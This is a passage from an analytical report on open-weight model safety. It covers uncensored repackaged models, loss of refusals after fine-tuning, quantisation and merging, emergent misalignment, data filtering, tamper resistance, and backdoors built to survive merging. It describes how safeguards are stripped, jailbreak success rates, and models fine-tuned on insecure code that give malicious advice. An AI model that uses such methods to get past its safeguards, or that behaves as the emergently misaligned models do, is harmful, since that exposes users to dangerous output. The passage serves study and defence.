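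Deleting every uncensored copy of a model would achieve little while the original remained public, because anyone could remove the safeguards again. Financial Times journalists removed them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). An effective recall would have to include the original Llama, which would also affect everyone who uses it for ordinary work.

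Only one event has partly tested whether removal works. The second-largest repackager, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs writes that copies of the repackager's models persist elsewhere, but describes no search that confirmed this. The claim is plausible because other people had made the originals and other accounts convert the same models.

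10a Labs concludes from this concentration that action against a few repackagers would affect more of the supply than comparable action against producers. This is probably true in the short run, but other accounts could take over the work, since conversion takes little skill and much of it is automated. Nobody has measured how quickly that would happen.

Lin and colleagues report that Hugging Face has so far mostly acted on individual reports from users. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in November, in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, that the company had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks. In July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having no safeguards, and many were still there.

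### What uncensored models answer

A model labelled "uncensored" on its model card may still refuse some requests. Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests to 20 uncensored models and 5 ordinary ones. The preprint reported a compliance rate of 74.1% for the uncensored models, which is the figure 10a Labs quotes. The later peer-reviewed version reported 80.0%, against 19.2% for the ordinary models. Both rates include answers that complied only in part. GPT-5 graded the answers, and in 99.7% of a sample of 300 it agreed with Sokhansanj on whether the model had complied.

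The 80% comes from 20 models that Sokhansanj picked to cover the main families, favouring large and recent ones, so it is not an estimate for all 8,608 repositories. Several of the 20 do not descend from any of the five ordinary models in the comparison. Some of the requests ask for a drug recipe or a phishing script aimed at elderly people. Others, such as one for a poem praising Tibetan independence, would break only Chinese rules, and many people would want a model to answer those. The grading measured whether a model complied, not whether its instructions would work.

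Lin and colleagues ran a similar test with other models and 55 other requests. The uncensored models answered 69% of the requests and the ordinary ones 23%. The two studies used different samples and got similar results, so the "uncensored" label is probably accurate for most of these models, although they still refuse a fair number of requests.

### Projects built on uncensored models

10a Labs also looked for uses of these models on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code. It found 1,643 projects that run on an uncensored model, recommend one or select one by default. It classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 (75%) as ambiguous, meaning they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes.

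No project was classed as harmless, although 16% were tools for processing documents. The malicious class is also broad, covering hacking, fraud, malware and any content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards, which could include erotic fiction about adults. Only nine projects were dedicated malware generators. A further 257 were cybersecurity tools, which can often serve either an attacker or a company testing its own defences.

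Lin and colleagues found a much lower figure. Two security professionals reviewed 229 GitHub projects that used uncensored models and judged 14 of them (6%) malicious. All 14 were for role-play or storytelling. The reviewers thought most of the rest had benign purposes. The two studies cover different periods, but much of the gap between 6% and 25% probably exists because different people defined the categories and set the boundaries in different places.

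Most of the projects are small. The 1,643 that 10a Labs counted had about 11,600 stars in total, or roughly seven each (users star projects they like or want to find again). New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025, but the rise began months before the jump in new uncensored models. 10a Labs attributes the growth in projects to Ollama, which had made uncensored models much easier to install. If that is right, a tripling in the number of uncensored models doesn't necessarily mean many more people are using them.

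### From counts to harm

A repository can cause harm only if someone downloads the model, asks it for something harmful, gets an answer that works and acts on it. The counts measure only how many repositories exist, and there is less evidence about each successive step.

Downloads give a rough idea of scale, though they don't show how many people downloaded the models. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads for all 8,608 repositories together, while one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million by itself.

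The download figures are also a poor measure of how much people use the repackaged copies. In Sokhansanj's data, quantised models make up 47.5% of repositories and 10.1% of downloads, but the account that 10a Labs names as the largest repackager has 21.5% of all downloads. The 10.1% and 21.5% figures are hard to reconcile, and Sokhansanj warns that the labels for quantisation are unreliable.

Some people have good reasons to use an uncensored model. A novelist may want help writing a convincing murderer, a researcher may need examples of abuse to train a filter, and a security team may want to attack its own network as a criminal would. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a start-up that sells access for this kind of security testing. Some security firms find such models valuable, while others prefer to fine-tune existing ones. The start-up had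 not yet set up robust identity checks, so it could not be sure that its customers were defenders.

Criminals can get unfiltered output without an uncensored copy. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd) describes a chatbot marketed to cybercriminals as having no filters. Researchers found that the service was reselling access to Grok, a hosted model from xAI, with the safeguards bypassed, so removing every uncensored model from public hubs would not have affected it.

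Good evidence of harm would be a criminal case in which investigators found an uncensored model and the suspect's conversations with it on the suspect's computer, and showed that the suspect had used the answers. To attribute the harm to the missing safeguards, they would also have to show that the suspect could not have got the same help as easily from a search engine or an ordinary chatbot. Estimating the total harm would require many such cases.

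None of these studies or reports describes a case involving text models that meets this standard. WYSU calls the evidence anecdotal. In one example, a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have asked an uncensored AI how much explosive it would take to destroy Trump Tower. In another, a user of a cybercrime forum wanted help with scam calls, and someone recommended a tool for removing safeguards. Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums and found 32 listings that involved uncensored models, most of them advertisements. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) describes a newer subscription service of this kind, which the security company Sophos found could generate malware. These cases show that people want such models and that others expect to make money from them, but not that anyone has carried out an attack with one.

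Commercial websites provide better evidence of use. Lin and colleagues identified 52 that ran on uncensored models, 37 of which offered erotic role-play. One had more than 14,000 active users and had hosted role-play scenarios involving child sexual abuse. The site banned such scenarios and had begun to delete them, but some users reworded theirs to evade the ban.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) state in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Neither Sokhansanj nor Lin and colleagues counted image generators, so both counts omit the modified models with the clearest record of harm.

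The lack of similar cases for text models is only weak evidence that they do little damage. An image can circulate and reach the police, whereas a conversation with a model on someone's own computer normally leaves no trace anywhere else.

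## Tests of models before and after fine-tuning

Counts of public models miss those that accidentally stopped refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning. Finding them requires running the same test on a model and its parent and comparing the results.

### What fine-tuning changes

In supervised fine-tuning, each training example pairs a request with the answer the developer wants. The model gives a probability to every fragment of that answer, and training shifts the weights to raise these probabilities. The quantity it tries to reduce is

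L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where x is the request and yₜ is fragment number t of the wanted answer. L would be zero if the model were certain of every fragment, and it grows as the probabilities fall.

The sum includes only the new examples. When the hospital in Tallinn fine-tunes Heron on clinical notes, L falls as the summaries improve, but it does not depend on whether Heron still refuses to help a poisoner. Many behaviours depend on the same weights, so a change that helps with notes can also disturb refusals, and the training does not correct this. The hospital could add some harmful requests and refusals to its examples, but it would have to think of doing so.

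Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in a model. In a common setup, the training program stores about 16 bytes per weight, including a precise copy of the weight, the direction in which to shift it and running averages of earlier shifts. A model with 8 billion weights therefore needs about 128 gigabytes of memory, several times what a gaming graphics card holds.

### The arithmetic of an adapter

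Most of a language model's weights are in large tables called matrices. A typical matrix in a mid-sized model has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 16.8 million weights, and it turns one list of 4,096 numbers into another. A low-rank adapter, the most common kind, leaves this matrix W frozen and trains two thin ones beside it. A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns. The model then uses

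W′ = W + BA.

A condenses the 4,096 incoming numbers to 8 (the adapter's rank), B expands those 8 back to 4,096, and the model adds the result to the output of W. A and B have 32,768 weights each, so the developer trains 65,536 weights instead of the 16.8 million in W, or 0.4% as many.

At the same ratio throughout, an adapter for the model with 8 billion weights has about 31 million weights. Training them takes half a gigabyte of memory at 16 bytes each. The frozen weights take another 16 gigabytes, or 4 if the developer quantises them to 4 bits. Even with some extra working memory, this fits on one gaming graphics card, and the finished adapter is a file of about 60 megabytes. A hobbyist can therefore fine-tune the model at home, which would otherwise require rented data-centre hardware.

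Training only 0.4% as many parameters as W contains can still change every weight in W, because the product BA is a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. The changes follow a restricted pattern, but this restriction does not protect refusals. Casper and colleagues list low-rank changes among the modifications that have impaired models' safety in experiments. A publisher can also add BA to W permanently and release the result as an ordinary weight file, which users may then mistake for a full fine-tune.

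### Weakened refusals and emergent misalignment

The early evidence that fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals came from laboratory experiments by Qi and colleagues in 2023. Casper and colleagues cite this work along with later studies, and note that several of the experiments used companies' fine-tuning APIs.

In 2025 researchers described a broader effect, now called emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. In an example from the 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues, models fine-tuned to write insecure code gave malicious advice about unrelated topics. One possible explanation is that a model can fit the training data in two ways. It can pick up a habit specific to code, or it can become more inclined to harm the user whatever the subject, which also makes insecure code more likely.

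The two findings call for different tests. Putting harmful requests to a model may reveal that its refusals have weakened, but this test could easily miss a model that still refuses those requests and gives dangerous answers to innocent questions. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own old code, which contains security holes, would have little reason to check what the model says about medicines.

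Research on emergent misalignment concerns harmful training examples, so it gives no direct reason to expect the same effect from a hospital's carefully written notes. However, the boundary between harmful and safe training data is uncertain. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models can infer general knowledge from scattered hints in their training data, and they consider it an open question whether data approved by a safety filter can still give rise to dangerous abilities.

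### Seventy-five public models and their parents

An experimenter who chooses the training data can show what fine-tuning is able to do, but not how often it happens in the models that people download. Chen and colleagues supplied some evidence on this in 2026. They took the 100 parent–child pairs on Hugging Face with the most combined downloads and dropped those in which either model lacked a prompt template (the format in which it expects requests). This left 75 pairs. They ran three tests on both models in each pair:

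- **Hallucination.** The model processes 10,000 passages from news articles, and a separate program judges whether its output is faithful to each passage.
- **Jailbreaks.** The model gets 520 prompts designed to elicit harmful output on subjects such as violence and cybercrime. The rate is the share that succeed.
- **Prompt injection.** Here an attacker hides an instruction in material that the model is working on, such as a web page it is summarising. The rate is the share of 4,900 cases in which the model follows the hidden instruction.

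Each rate runs from 0 to 1. The table gives the median change from parent to child, with the range in brackets where Chen and colleagues state one. The ranges leave out some outliers.

| Kind of fine-tuning | Pairs | Hallucination | Jailbreaks | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 19 | −0.06 (−0.21 to 0.07) | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.36) | +0.22 (0.16 to 0.36) |
| Adapters and similar | 16 | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.00) | −0.04 (−0.09 to 0.01) | 0.00 (−0.08 to 0.03) |
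| Other or unclear | 40 | 0.00 | −0.02 | +0.11 |

The clearest result is for prompt injection. After full fine-tuning, a typical model followed 22 more hidden instructions in every hundred than its parent did. With 4,900 cases per model, chance could explain a difference of about two in a hundred, so the effect is real for these models. Fine-tuning often makes a model better at following instructions, and this may extend to instructions that an attacker has planted, though Chen and colleagues did not test that explanation. The finding matters most for models that read email or web pages, where strangers can write some of the input.

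The jailbreak results vary much more. The median change was −0.03, so at least ten of the 19 fully fine-tuned models were as hard to jailbreak as their parents or slightly harder. But the largest increase was +0.36, which means that the model complied with roughly 190 more of the 520 prompts. These figures suggest that the effect of full fine-tuning on jailbreak risk is hard to predict, since a developer can't tell from the median whether their own model is one of the bad cases. That is a weaker claim than the one Chen and colleagues make in their advice to developers, which says that full fine-tuning "often amplifies" the risk.

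Models fine-tuned with adapters changed little on any of the three tests, apart from a few outliers for prompt injection, and Chen and colleagues recommend adapters where safety and stability come first. This may be good advice, but the comparison was not controlled, because developers were not randomly assigned a method. They may have chosen adapters for small adjustments of style and full fine-tuning for larger changes, in which case some of the difference comes from the purpose and the data. A fair comparison would train the same parent model on the same examples with both methods.

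The samples are also small. A fault that affects one adapter in twenty has a 44% chance of not appearing in the sample of 16 (0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.44). The 40 pairs in the last row include models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of having it copy them, and models whose publishers did not say enough to classify them. All 75 pairs are popular. Large organisations probably made many of them and tested them more than a hobbyist would, so accidental damage could well be more common among the hundreds of thousands of obscure fine-tunes.

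Each of the 75 comparisons covers a single step. Chen and colleagues also followed six longer chains and found the same patterns in most of them. This is somewhat reassuring, but six chains provide very little data about how damage accumulates.

### Quantised copies

To test the effects of quantisation, Chen and colleagues compared four models with copies at 8, 4 and 2 bits per weight. Two were small Sailor chat models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion weights, and the others had 7 and 8 billion. The 8-bit and 4-bit copies mostly behaved like the originals on all three tests. Hallucination generally increased at lower precision, especially in the Sailor models, while the two larger models changed little.

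The paper's introduction states that jailbreaks tend to become more frequent at 2 bits, but its results section reports that jailbreak and prompt-injection rates often drop suddenly at that level, again mainly in the Sailor models. The results section is probably more reliable because it describes the plotted measurements.

A model can have a lower jailbreak rate without being safer. With 2 bits, each weight can take only four levels within its group, and a small model may become too damaged to carry out any instruction, harmful or not. Testing whether the 2-bit copies can still answer ordinary questions would help show whether this explains their lower rate.

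The result is mildly encouraging for someone who wants to run a mid-sized model at 4 bits. But it is based on only four models, and one of them is a role-play model labelled not safe for work, which may have refused few requests even before quantisation. Casper and colleagues also cite experiments in which quantisation impaired safety.

### Removing hazardous material before training

If a model could explain how to make a weapon but refuses to, its safety depends on every later change preserving that refusal. Removing the hazardous material from the training data avoids this dependence.

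The most encouraging test comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. The researchers removed material related to biological threats from a model's initial training data, then tested how well the model resisted fine-tuning meant to teach it that material. Filtering was over ten times more effective than defences added after training, without a significant loss of performance, according to the institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. Casper and colleagues report that models trained on the filtered data withstood thousands of fine-tuning steps, each of which is one update of the weights, usually based on several examples. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, but it also removed many harmless documents.

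Other attempts at filtering have been less successful. OpenAI's researchers found one form of it ineffective for gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model. Developers seldom publish how much they removed or how much computing the filter used, so it is hard to tell why some attempts succeed and others fail. From the studies so far, Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering gives durable protection when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets narrow scientific topics or simple tendencies such as writing offensive text or complying with harmful requests.

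Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it is given. In the biological experiment, the filtered model could still answer questions about threats when the researchers gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. A model connected to a search engine might find such a document itself. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, so a model that lacks knowledge of a field may also search it badly. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

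Filtering training data is also difficult in practice, because the data comes in many languages and whether a text is harmful often depends on its context. Larger models may learn from fewer examples, so a filter that was adequate for a small model might let too much through for a large one. A developer may discover the failure only after training is finished, and would then have to start again.

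Only an upstream developer can filter the initial training data, and filtering helps only with knowledge that users can do without. Northgate could perhaps remove information about biological weapons from Heron's training data, but it could hardly remove drug doses, because a model for doctors has to know what an overdose is. Filtering also does little to protect the behaviour that keeps the medicines app from giving that knowledge to patients carelessly.

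### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking is difficult to filter out of training data because attackers and defenders need much the same skills, and both build on ordinary programming. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, is a commercial example of such filtering. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company had found hacking material in mid-training, in which a model studies selected data after its initial training, and in reinforcement learning. It removed the material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

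Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training on top. Anything K3 had learned about hacking was therefore still in the weights, so this measure is weaker than the filtering in the British experiment.

Moonshot's in-house test asks a model to exploit real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives four scores:

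| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved well over twice as many as K3. K3 was already capable. On a different test, the US standards agency NIST had found it better than GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model for hacking as of June 2026. Most of the improvement since K3 therefore came from training that did not include the hacking material Moonshot removed. Much of it was presumably a by-product of making the model better at programming and more persistent on long tasks, which is what customers pay for.

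Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as The Indian Express quoted it. This is a narrower aim than making the model harmless. By Moonshot's own scores, the uncut version would have overtaken DeepSeek's model and the released one does not, so the cuts helped achieve that aim. They do less to stop an attacker, who can download DeepSeek's model instead. The comparison also doesn't measure how durable the cuts are. Testing that would require fine-tuning the released model on hacking tasks and seeing how quickly it recovers the 9.5 points it lost.

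### Training for resistance to tampering

A developer can try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model by training it further, which researchers call unlearning. Some methods also prepare the model for later tampering. One approach repeatedly simulates an attack during training. It fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on harmful examples, measures how much the copy has learned, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would be less effective. The training also rewards the model for keeping its ordinary abilities. Other methods scramble the model's internal signals on dangerous topics or remove the weights that seem most involved.

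Developers of defences against harmful fine-tuning often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers test them, the best withstand only several hundred fine-tuning steps, according to Casper and colleagues. Outside teams have repeatedly undone these defences with further fine-tuning, sometimes in minutes and with fewer than 100 examples. The gap may exist partly because developers train each defence against a narrow class of attacks, so it fails against others. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

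Even a much better defence might not hinder an attacker much. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting suitable training examples could be harder, but nobody knows how much it would slow an attacker down.

Another proposal is to teach the model false information about dangerous procedures, so that an attacker who gets past its refusals receives instructions that don't work. So far, such edits do not hold reliably when users rephrase a question, and they can introduce errors into the model's related knowledge.

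Most of these tests involve someone trying to recover the dangerous knowledge, so they are a poor guide to the kind of accidental damage that Qi and colleagues found, where the person fine-tuning the model would be glad to keep its refusals. For that person, mixing refusals into the training data and repeating the safety tests afterwards is probably more useful than tamper resistance.

### Sixteen open problems

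Casper and colleagues set out 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, grouped by stage of a model's life.

| Stage | Open problems |
|---|---|
| Training data | How the success of filtering varies between kinds of harm; how to filter across languages, media and sizes of model; how abilities emerge from the data |
| Training methods | How to make unlearning resist tampering; how to edit a model's beliefs without side effects; how to stop a model from using harmful information that it retrieves |
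| Tests under tampering | How to build rigorous benchmarks; which modifications to include when estimating the worst case; how to identify the attacks and defences that matter; how to test thousands of models |
| Staged release | How easily attackers could reconstruct the withheld part of a model; how to make partial release cheaper; whether special hardware or encryption is practical |
| Tracing | How to make watermarks survive modification; how to infer ancestry at scale; how to prove the way a model was trained |

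In a staged release, the developer first gives people partial access and watches for problems before publishing everything. One version puts most of a model on the user's computer and keeps a few layers on the developer's server. Attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden portion, at least in small models, and the constant traffic between the two machines slows the model down. Another version would publish encrypted weights, but current methods work only on models with tens of millions of weights, hundreds of times fewer than the mid-sized models in Chen and colleagues' tests.

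Tracing tools tend to fail where they are needed. Watermarks can become undetectable after fine-tuning, quantisation or merging, the changes a developer would most want to trace a model through. Mapping the ancestry of all the models on a hub from their weights would take millions of comparisons, and current methods can't handle a model with several parents. A developer could in principle prove cryptographically that it left certain data out of training, but for a large model this takes an impractical amount of computation.

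Developers could test their models under tampering without a research breakthrough, but they rarely report doing so. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of the most downloaded language model from each of ten organisations, all released in 2025. Six organisations mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, some in only a sentence or two. None mentioned tamper-resistant training. Only OpenAI reported testing its model, gpt-oss, by fine-tuning it for harm before release. The other developers may have done more than they reported, but anyone building on their models can't count on it.

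Downstream developers interviewed by Chen and colleagues said that most of them could not afford thorough benchmark testing. That may be true of a full safety evaluation, but anyone with the hardware to fine-tune a model can also run 520 prompts through it before and after fine-tuning. Doing so would probably have caught the worst cases among the 75 pairs.

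## Tests of merged models

A fine-tuned model usually has one parent, so a developer can run the same test on both models and see what changed. A merged model has at least two parents, and each may have passed its own tests. Whether the merged model also passes depends partly on the formula used to combine the parents' weights.

### Adding up the changes

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) set out the arithmetic behind much of today's merging. Subtracting the base model's weights from a fine-tuned model's weights leaves a list of differences, called a task vector, which contains everything that fine-tuning changed. To merge several fine-tuned models, a developer multiplies each list by a scale and adds the results to the base:

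merged = base + Σ (scale × difference).

Suppose a model had only two weights. The base is (10, 20), a version fine-tuned for maths is (14, 19) and a version fine-tuned for code is (7, 26). The fine-tuned versions differ from the base by (4, −1) and (−3, 6). Adding both differences to the base at a scale of 1 gives a merged model of (10 + 4 − 3, 20 − 1 + 6) = (11, 25). Halving the differences first, a scale of 0.5, gives (10.5, 22.5), which is the average of the two fine-tuned models.

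The parents normally have to share a base because a weight has meaning only in relation to the rest of its network. Reordering a network's units, along with their connections, leaves its behaviour unchanged, and two models trained from different random starts will almost never end up with the same order. If one model stores a skill as (10, 20), an unrelated model might store it as (20, 10). Averaging the two gives (15, 15), which may not work like either. *MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) calls merging across different bases an open problem. Even a common ancestor may not be enough. Merging CodeLlama and Llama-2-Chat, which both descend from Llama 2, severely degraded performance. *MergeBench* attributes such failures to differences in layout and in how models split text into fragments.

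Later methods try to deal with conflicting changes. In the example, the changes of +4 and −3 to the first weight nearly cancel out, so the merged model keeps little of what either parent learned there. TIES first discards the smallest changes, here the −1. For each weight, it then picks the direction with the larger total and drops any change that goes the other way. It drops the code model's −3 and keeps +4 and +6, which gives (14, 26) at a scale of 1. DARE drops a random share of each model's changes and enlarges the rest to compensate, so if it drops half, it doubles the others.

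He et al. merged specialist models for maths, code, languages, following instructions and safety, using eight base models with 2 to 9 billion weights. The merging methods they compared kept between 83% and 90% of the specialists' performance on average. That is a good result for methods that need little or no training, but an average over five skills can hide a large loss in one of them.

### How two safe parents can have an unsafe child

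In a hypothetical example, each model has a refusal score and refuses a harmful request if its score is at least 0.5. The base model scores 1.0. Fine-tuning it separately for maths and for code produces two models that each score 0.7, so both still refuse. If a merge adds both changes to the base model in full, the score falls by 0.3 twice, to 0.4, and the merged model complies. If the merge averages the changes instead, the score falls only to 0.7, and the merged model still refuses.

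At a scale of s, the score is 1 − 0.6s, so the merged model refuses as long as s is below about 0.83. Developers often try several scales and keep the one that performs best. If they test only maths and code, their results won't show whether the scale they chose is so high that the model no longer refuses.

The example treats refusal as a single number, but a real model may refuse a request in English and answer it in Estonian, or refuse a plain request and answer a disguised one. The example also assumes that the effects of separate changes add up. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) gives some support for this, finding that the internal signals of a model with two changes are roughly the sum of the signals from models with one change each. But a rough sum may not be accurate enough near a threshold. Finally, the example treats both parents'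 changes as equally large.

A merged model can keep one parent's abilities and lose most of the other's. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) found this in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, where they fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small Google model, on different safety tasks. One copy learned to grade how harmful a medical request is, from 0 to 3, and got 77% of the grades right. The other learned to refuse jailbreaks and refused 88% of them. The researchers then merged the two by four standard methods, weighting them equally. The merged models still refused 81% to 85% of jailbreaks, but they graded at most 12.9% of requests correctly, which is worse than guessing.

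The two sets of changes hardly conflicted. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones, was 0.011. However, the refusal changes were four to five times as large as the grading changes in every layer, probably because the refusal copy had trained on about 29 times as many examples. When Choudhary and colleagues gave both copies the same number of examples, three of the four methods still produced models that could no longer grade. The fourth produced a model that got 20% of the grades right but refused only 29% of jailbreaks.

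Size therefore matters but doesn't seem to explain everything. Part of the explanation may be that the first parent responds to a harmful request with a grade and the second with a refusal, and a merged model can't easily do both. The figures come from one pair of parents with a billion weights each, so they may not carry over to larger models. Still, a team that tested only refusals would probably have approved all the original merges.

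The medicines app also needed judgement, for instance about when to send a patient to a doctor. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of merging methods, lists among its open challenges how to combine medical models without losing their safeguards, including accuracy and proper expression of uncertainty.

### Popular merged models

Chen and colleagues tested eight widely downloaded merged models, of which their paper names only seven. They compared each with its parents on the tests they had used for fine-tuning, which cover hallucination, jailbreaks and prompt injection. A merged model's risk was usually close to that of its safest or riskiest parent, and rarely near the parents' average. For example, the hallucination rate of two merged models approached the best parent's, while that of another almost matched the worst parent's.

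This counts against the idea that averaging the weights averages the risk, but the evidence is weak. Chen and colleagues give no threshold for what counts as close to a parent. Most of the named models have only two parents, and a merged model whose risk fell at random between those of its two parents would be nearer to one of them than to the midpoint half the time. One of the seven, Beyonder-4x7B-v3, is also a different kind of merge, judging by its name. Such models keep parts of several parents side by side and select among them for each fragment of text, so the formula above doesn't describe them.

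Chen and colleagues suggest that a parent close to the boundary between two behaviours, such as refusing and complying, can dominate the others, but they did not test this. The results from Gemma point to another possibility, that the parent with the larger changes dominates. If so, a developer could often predict which parent will dominate by measuring the changes before merging. Chen and colleagues report no such measurements, so their eight groups can't show which explanation is correct.

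They advise testing every parent, since a developer can learn little about the merged model from testing only one. This is sensible but limited. If all the parents do well, the merged model probably will too, although the toy example shows how it might not. If one parent does badly, the developer learns only that the merged model could be about as bad.

### One unsafe parent

In an early study, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024), Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues found that merging a model without proper safety training into a group of safe ones can make the result unsafe. They sent the merged models a fixed set of prompts and used Llama Guard, an automatic classifier, to judge the answers.

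In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) have since systematically varied the models being merged and how they are merged. They started from three safety-trained models with 7 or 8 billion weights and merged each with either a model fine-tuned for maths or an uncensored model. They used four methods and five scales from 0.2 to 1, which made 120 merged models. They gave each merged model 400 harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful only if two automatic judges agreed that it was. The table gives the share of requests that produced a harmful answer, with the range over all methods and scales.

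| Starting model | Before merging | With the maths model | With the uncensored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 6–8% | 18–55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 8–18% | 24–61% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 50–67% | 51–65% |

The merging method hardly mattered. At any given scale, the four methods gave results within 3.5 percentage points of each other. The scale mattered a great deal for Llama and Qwen, with the bad model doing more harm as its share increased. With the simplest method, Qwen's rate rose from 27% at a scale of 0.2 to 60% at a scale of 1.

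Mistral refused relatively few requests to begin with, and even merging in the maths model made it less safe. Merging the maths model into Llama and Qwen appears to have made them safer, but Ma and colleagues attribute most of that apparent improvement to how the judges scored requests for copyrighted text.

Each of the 120 merges combines a starting model with a single fine-tuned one. (At a scale of 1, the basic formula returns the fine-tuned model.) The merges therefore show the effect of adding more or less of one model's fine-tuning, but not whether small losses from two safe parents add up as in the toy example.

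### Hidden faults

Researchers have built components that pass safety tests alone but fail once merged. In *From Purity to Peril*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that even the detectors given the most information found nothing wrong before merging.

A parent model can also contain a fault that appears only when the input includes a particular trigger. Merging sometimes removes such a fault by diluting it. In *DiffSafeMerge*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this on image generators, in 14 cases where one or both parents contained a hidden fault. After plain averaging, the fault had disappeared in ten cases. In one it appeared in 0.2% of the images made with the trigger, and in the other three it appeared in 48% to 100% of them. In those three cases, the fault's makers had designed it to survive merging. Averaging may therefore give some protection against faults that weren't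 designed to survive it, but a developer can't rely on it against a deliberate attack.

### Testing the merged model

The obvious defence is to test the finished model, which can reveal a problem whichever parent it came from, but the test has to be demanding enough. Ma and colleagues tested some of their merged models harder by trying to get round the refusals on 50 of the harmful requests. One method, an automatic search for text that defeats a refusal, raised the rate of harmful answers from 10–24% to 28–38% in the maths merges of Qwen. The maths merges of Llama stayed at 12% or below.

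A few publicly known jailbreak prompts worked better than the search. With these prompts, the Qwen merges gave harmful answers to 66–76% of requests and the Llama merges to 22–24%. A merge based on Gemma-2-9B gave harmful answers to only 2% of plain requests, but the jailbreak prompts raised this to 60%.

The merged models mostly inherited their weakness to these prompts from the base models. Before any merging, Gemma already gave harmful answers to 64% of the requests with the same prompts, and Qwen to 76%. Plain requests did not reveal the weakness, but a developer could have found it by testing the base models with these prompts before choosing what to merge.

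Such a test needn't take many requests. On one Qwen merge, the most effective prompt alone did about as well as the whole set, so a developer could have found most of the problem with 50 additional requests. The automatic search needs much more computing and almost completely missed the weakness in Gemma. With 50 requests, the margin of error is up to 14 percentage points either way, so the test can detect a rate of 60% but not a small deterioration.

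Automatic judges can also miss subtle damage. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes merged-model answers that a toxicity classifier rated acceptable, although other measures showed they had drifted from the safety-trained parent's answers.

### Adding safety data

Hammoud and colleagues proposed using artificially generated safety examples when optimising how to combine the parent models. According to Ma and colleagues, a developer has to repeat this optimisation for every new merge.

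In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tune one copy of a model for a task and another on up to 2,500 examples of safe responses to harmful prompts. They use the safety data only once and then reuse the safe copy. For each adapted layer of the task model, they check how far its changes depart from the direction of the original safety training, which is the difference between the safety-trained model and the version before that training. If a layer departs too far, they blend in the same layer from the safe copy.

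The tests of this repair used four models, each fine-tuned once for maths and once for medical questions. After fine-tuning, between 12.5% and 28.3% of answers on one test were harmful. The repair reduced this to between 7.5% and 11.1%, while accuracy on the task changed by between −0.4 and +2.8 percentage points. The developer must train the safe copy, but only once for each base model.

Ma and colleagues applied a version of this repair to a merge of Qwen with an uncensored model. It undid the damage from merging but not the original Qwen's weakness to jailbreaks. The rate of harmful answers to plain requests fell from 46% to about 17%, slightly below that of the original Qwen, and maths accuracy held up. With the jailbreak prompts, the rate was still 74%, about the same as for the original.

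A safety method can also seem to reduce a model's abilities more than it does. *LED-Merging* (2025) combines a safety-trained Llama 3 model with specialist models, using a method designed to keep the weights that matter most to each. Merging the safety-trained model with a code specialist cut harmful answers to 14.75%, from 61.25% for the specialist alone. When it was merged with a maths specialist, the result solved 52% of maths problems, against 79% for the specialist alone. But TIES, a merging method with no special protection for safety, reached 53% on the same pair, so nearly all of the loss seems to come from merging itself rather than from the protection.

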